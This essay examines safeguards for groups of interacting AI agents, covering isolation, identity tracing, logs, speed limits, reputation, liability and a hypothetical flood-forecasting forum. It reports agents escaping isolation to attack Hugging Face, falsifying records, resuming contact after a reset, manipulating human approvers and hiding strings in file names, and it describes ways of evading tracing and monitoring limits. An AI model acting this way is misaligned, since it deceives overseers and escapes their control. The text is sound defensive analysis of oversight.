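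No single company can decide how permeable the whole economy is, because if one firm keeps its agents off the open internet, its competitors may win customers by connecting theirs.

Isolating a group of agents protects outsiders but cuts the agents off from customers, experiments and outside readers that could correct their false beliefs. Researchers also can't tell from a sealed simulation whether the agents would behave the same way if the consequences were real. Opening the group addresses both problems, but it also exposes the agents to injected instructions and allows them to harm real people. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "leakage problem", since every channel that makes a group useful is also a possible route for harm.

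Operators can set different limits on what agents receive and what they send out. They can let measurements, papers and criticism in while a person approves whatever goes out. Outside information can then still correct many of the agents' mistakes, but the setting is somewhat less realistic because the agents can observe the world but rarely act on it. Some information can still get out without approval. A web search, for example, sends out the words of the query, so the agents would need to search stored copies of web pages instead. Agents may also produce more requests than people can read, or manipulate the people who approve them.

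### What each safeguard prevents and costs

| Safeguard | What it mainly prevents | Main cost | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from real systems | Harm to outsiders | Less correction and realism | OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents found a way to communicate and reached Hugging Face |
| Verified identity and a responsible owner | Crowds of fake members, and harm nobody answers for | Less privacy | Tracing worked in tests with models that a company hosts |
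| Readable logs | Harm that nobody can explain | Storage, privacy and reviewers' time | METR reconstructed much of the Hugging Face attack from transcripts, although agents had falsified some records |
| Review of shared memory and skill files | One bad file reaching every agent | Delay | In a small trial of nightly tests, part of the measured gain was probably chance |
| Limits on copying and speed | Rapid spread and overloaded systems | Slower work | Anthropic's flooded job queue demonstrates the problem but not the remedy |
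| Outside data and human correction | Drift and the loss of rare responses | People's time, and a route for attackers | A tenth of the original text kept a small model's performance nearly stable |
| Power to stop or reset the group | Harm that continues after discovery | Lost work, and a switch that someone could misuse | OpenAI erased a message board, but some agents were exchanging messages again within a day of restarting |

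Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare safeguards outside the agents to traffic lights, which make roads safer in a different way from driver training. One of their proposals is identity binding, which means checking who a person or company is and linking that identity to an agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and reveal it only when necessary, for instance in a legal case. An agent could also have an ID that connects it to any sub-agents it creates.

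Reduced anonymity can discourage whistleblowers, and a leaked register would help attackers choose targets. Someone could register repeatedly under false names. Possible defences, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as proof of personhood, include scanning people's irises and asking people already in the system to vouch for newcomers.

Certificates of good behaviour may offer false assurance. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking. One study found that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without, perhaps because untrustworthy sites had more reason to want one.

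A register doesn't help if a harmful agent's owner never signs up. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose in *Who Owns This Agent?* that such an agent be traced through the company that hosts its model. Suppose an unknown agent is harassing a shop's staff. The shop can't see which account is behind the messages. The model company can, but it can't see the harassment. An authorized body, such as the police, places a unique code in a reply that the agent will read, then asks the company to search its logs from those few minutes for the code.

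In tests, this identified the right session almost every time if the owner did nothing to evade it. Some owners may use software that rewrites incoming text, which would remove the code. Investigators then have to put the signal in something the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of topic and tone. Chocron and colleagues report that this also worked against owners who tried to evade it. The method can't trace agents whose owners run the model on their own computers, and it depends on the model company keeping logs and cooperating. Hugging Face had no comparable method in July, and nothing in the attack traffic gave it a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source.

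Tomašev and colleagues suggest chaining log entries so that each includes a digital fingerprint of the one before, which makes any later change obvious. The chain can't show whether an entry was true to begin with, so the surrounding software, not the agent, should write the log. Even an accurate log may leave the cause of a failure unclear. Ferrarotti and colleagues point to two layers of opacity, one inside each model and another in the interaction between models.

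An agent can also make a shared memory less useful without adding anything malicious, by filling it with repetition that makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for adding text, which would be high if, say, 95 per cent of the text duplicated existing entries. However, such a fee could discourage agents from reporting that they had independently confirmed a result.

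Speed limits give people time to react. In the earlier model of spread, suppose each affected agent affects 1.5 others per round and people need 12 hours to notice. If agents read the forum every four hours, about eight will be following the harmful instruction by then. If they read it every hour, the formula gives 387, enough to reach much of a 100-member forum.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that software should monitor for anomalies, a second automated system should place temporary holds, and human experts should decide the difficult cases. Agents may learn to stay just below a fixed limit, so their later paper recommends secret limits that change. But honest owners then can't tell which rule their agent has broken, which makes a decision hard to challenge. Limits also need to apply to every member, because safety checks take time and money, and careful agents may otherwise lose business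 to careless ones.

Combining safeguards helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a harmful file has a 10 per cent chance of passing each of three checks. It passes all three 0.1 per cent of the time if the checks fail independently, but 10 per cent of the time if they always fail together. A monitor that runs on the same model as the agents may miss the same problems they do, so at least one check should use a different model, fixed rules or a person.

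Stopping a whole group is harder than stopping one agent, because an agent may have delegated work to sub-agents running elsewhere. Overseers need a record of those sub-agents and a safe way to resume work after a false alarm. Central control also creates a risk, because someone who took over the record and the stop switch could disable the safeguards or use them against the group's members.

### Reputation, courts and peer review

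Human institutions depend on people keeping their identities and memories. A dishonest trader can't easily become someone else, but an agent's owner can copy it, erase its memory or put a different model behind the same account. Anthropic adds that agents have "no colleague who remembers them".

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as capital that brings in future business. In simplified form, honesty pays if

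*G* < *L* + *κ* + *s*

where *G* is the gain from cheating once, *L* the future income lost with the reputation, *κ* the direct cost of getting back into business, and *s* any deposit the cheat forfeits. As an invented example, suppose an agent earns $50 a week from its good name and a replacement identity would take ten weeks to reach the same position. With no deposit or other costs, cheating to gain $300 doesn't pay, but cheating to gain $2,000 does. A better reputation increases the loss from cheating, but it also attracts larger jobs and so increases the temptation. A deposit of more than $1,500 would make honesty pay again, at the price of tying up honest owners' money.

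A forum can discourage members with bad records from rejoining under new identities by distrusting all newcomers, but this penalizes honest newcomers for other members' misconduct. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) treats this as an inherent drawback for the community. It also warns of members who build a good reputation in order to exploit it, and of groups that inflate one another's ratings, as citation cartels do in science.

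These problems already affect ERC-8004, a proposed standard for registering agents and their ratings that has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) found that most of the registered identities were placeholders, and that people widely used fake identities to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains it studied. According to *AgentValve* (2026), submitting a rating on Ethereum costs a median of $0.055, so a thousand fake ratings would cost about $55. One remedy is to accept a rating only if the two agents can prove they did business together, and to limit the combined influence of reviewers funded by the same source.

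Copying also makes it hard to decide which agents should carry a reputation record. If every copy of a trusted agent inherits its record, a thousand agents can gain trust at once from that single record. But copies tend to behave alike, so buyers lose useful information if none of them inherits it. Attaching the record to the owner avoids part of this problem, because the owner loses the money and remains after the agent disappears.

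A court similarly needs a defendant it can hold to account. Deleting an agent may not deter anyone if its owner can start another, and copies of an agent that give the same testimony are hardly independent witnesses. Peer review fails in a similar way when the reviewers and the author share a model and therefore its mistakes. But copying can also help investigators, who could restart an agent from a saved state and change one message to see whether the agent still causes the same harm, which they cannot do with a person.

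### Who would be liable?

An AI agent is not a legal entity, as Chan and colleagues note, so an injured person would have to bring a claim against a human or an organization. That could be the model's developer, the business that deployed the agent, its user or the operator of the place where the agents met. Tomašev and colleagues argue that who is liable may depend on whether the cause was a faulty model, a malicious request, an attack by another agent or misalignment that arose only from the interaction. A malicious request would suggest that the user is liable, for example, but it is much less clear who should pay if everyone acted reasonably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

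Tomašev and colleagues propose treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, as the law treats a company. But a loose group of agents may lack the directors and assets that a company has. An injured person could win a lawsuit against the group and receive nothing unless the agents' owners had bought insurance or paid deposits. Insurers could also refuse to cover agents without adequate controls.

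Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to be told when they are dealing with an AI system. The duty is to inform people, so it does not by itself give one agent a way to learn who is behind another.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, guidance that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, distinguishes systems that one organization governs, shared systems whose members have agreed on rules, and open environments with no central authority. An organization can stop everything in its own system. Stopping everything in a shared system depends on the other members, and in an open environment it depends on public infrastructure and collective action. The guidance is not law or government policy. It describes the gaps where no existing body can act but doesn't recommend how to fill them.

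### A research forum for 100 agents

Suppose that 50 university groups create a forum to study whether agents can teach one another to forecast river floods. In it, 100 agents choose their own topics and partners. Anthropic's search for software flaws is a partial precedent for this hypothetical project. The universities agree on common rules, so the forum is neither private nor open like Moltbook.

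Each group proves its identity to the operator and names a person who will answer the phone at any hour. The operator keeps the names private, gives each agent an ID, and links any sub-agents to that ID. No group may enter more than two agents, so at least 26 groups would have to conspire to control a majority of votes. The agents arrive without passwords, private data or access to email. They run on several models, which the operator has tested to make sure they don't all fail on the same problems.

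The agents can read an approved library of papers and river records, and new measurements arrive every week. They can't send anything out, but an agent that expects a flood can alert a hydrologist on call, who decides whether to contact the authorities. This prevents agents from frightening a town with a false alarm, but it could also delay a correct warning.

Each agent may post once an hour, which limits the whole forum to 2,400 posts a day. At 30 seconds per post, reading them all would take a person 20 hours. Someone therefore reads a random 120 posts each day, which takes one hour. If 1 per cent of posts contain a problem, the sample has about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.1 per cent do, the chance is about 11 per cent, so software has to scan every post for the rarer problems.

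One agent writes a skill file for filling gaps in rainfall data. The others can discuss it but not load it. The operator tests it on records the agents have never seen, checks that agents using it still refuse harmful requests, and has a person review the text. The reviewer rejects the file if it contains a command to fetch further instructions from the internet, as Moltbook's skill file does. If the file passes, five agents try it for a week before the rest may load it. Any edit starts the process again, so even a good method takes at least a week to reach most agents.

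Once a month, hydrologists compare the forum's most popular claims with the new measurements. They post corrections and move refuted claims from the shared memory to an archive.

In the tenth week, software detects that 30 agents are exchanging unreadable strings through file names in the shared code. It immediately limits every agent to one post every six hours and blocks new skill files. If a staff member can't find an innocent explanation within half an hour, she pauses all 100 agents, since any of them may have read the strings. She doesn't need the owners' consent, and the stop control is on a machine that no agent can reach.

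The operator restores the memories, skill files and code to their state on the day before the first string appeared. This also removes legitimate work done since then, unless people check it and put it back. Any group that trained a model on the forum's text must also return to earlier weights. A panel that includes an outsider then decides whether the forum may reopen.

The founding agreement makes each group responsible for its agents' instructions and makes the operator responsible for the files it approved. An insurance fund covers harm with no single identifiable cause. The agreement binds only the members, so an injured outsider could still bring a claim against any of them.

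After six months, the groups test what the forum has produced. They start 40 new agents, give a random half of them the forum's skill files, and have all 40 forecast floods on rivers that no agent in the forum studied. If the agents with the files do better, the forum has produced knowledge that others can use. The studies of Moltbook posts could not establish this. The operator then stops the agents and their sub-agents, cancels their IDs and deletes their working memories. It keeps the logs under seal because some harm may become apparent only after the forum has closed.
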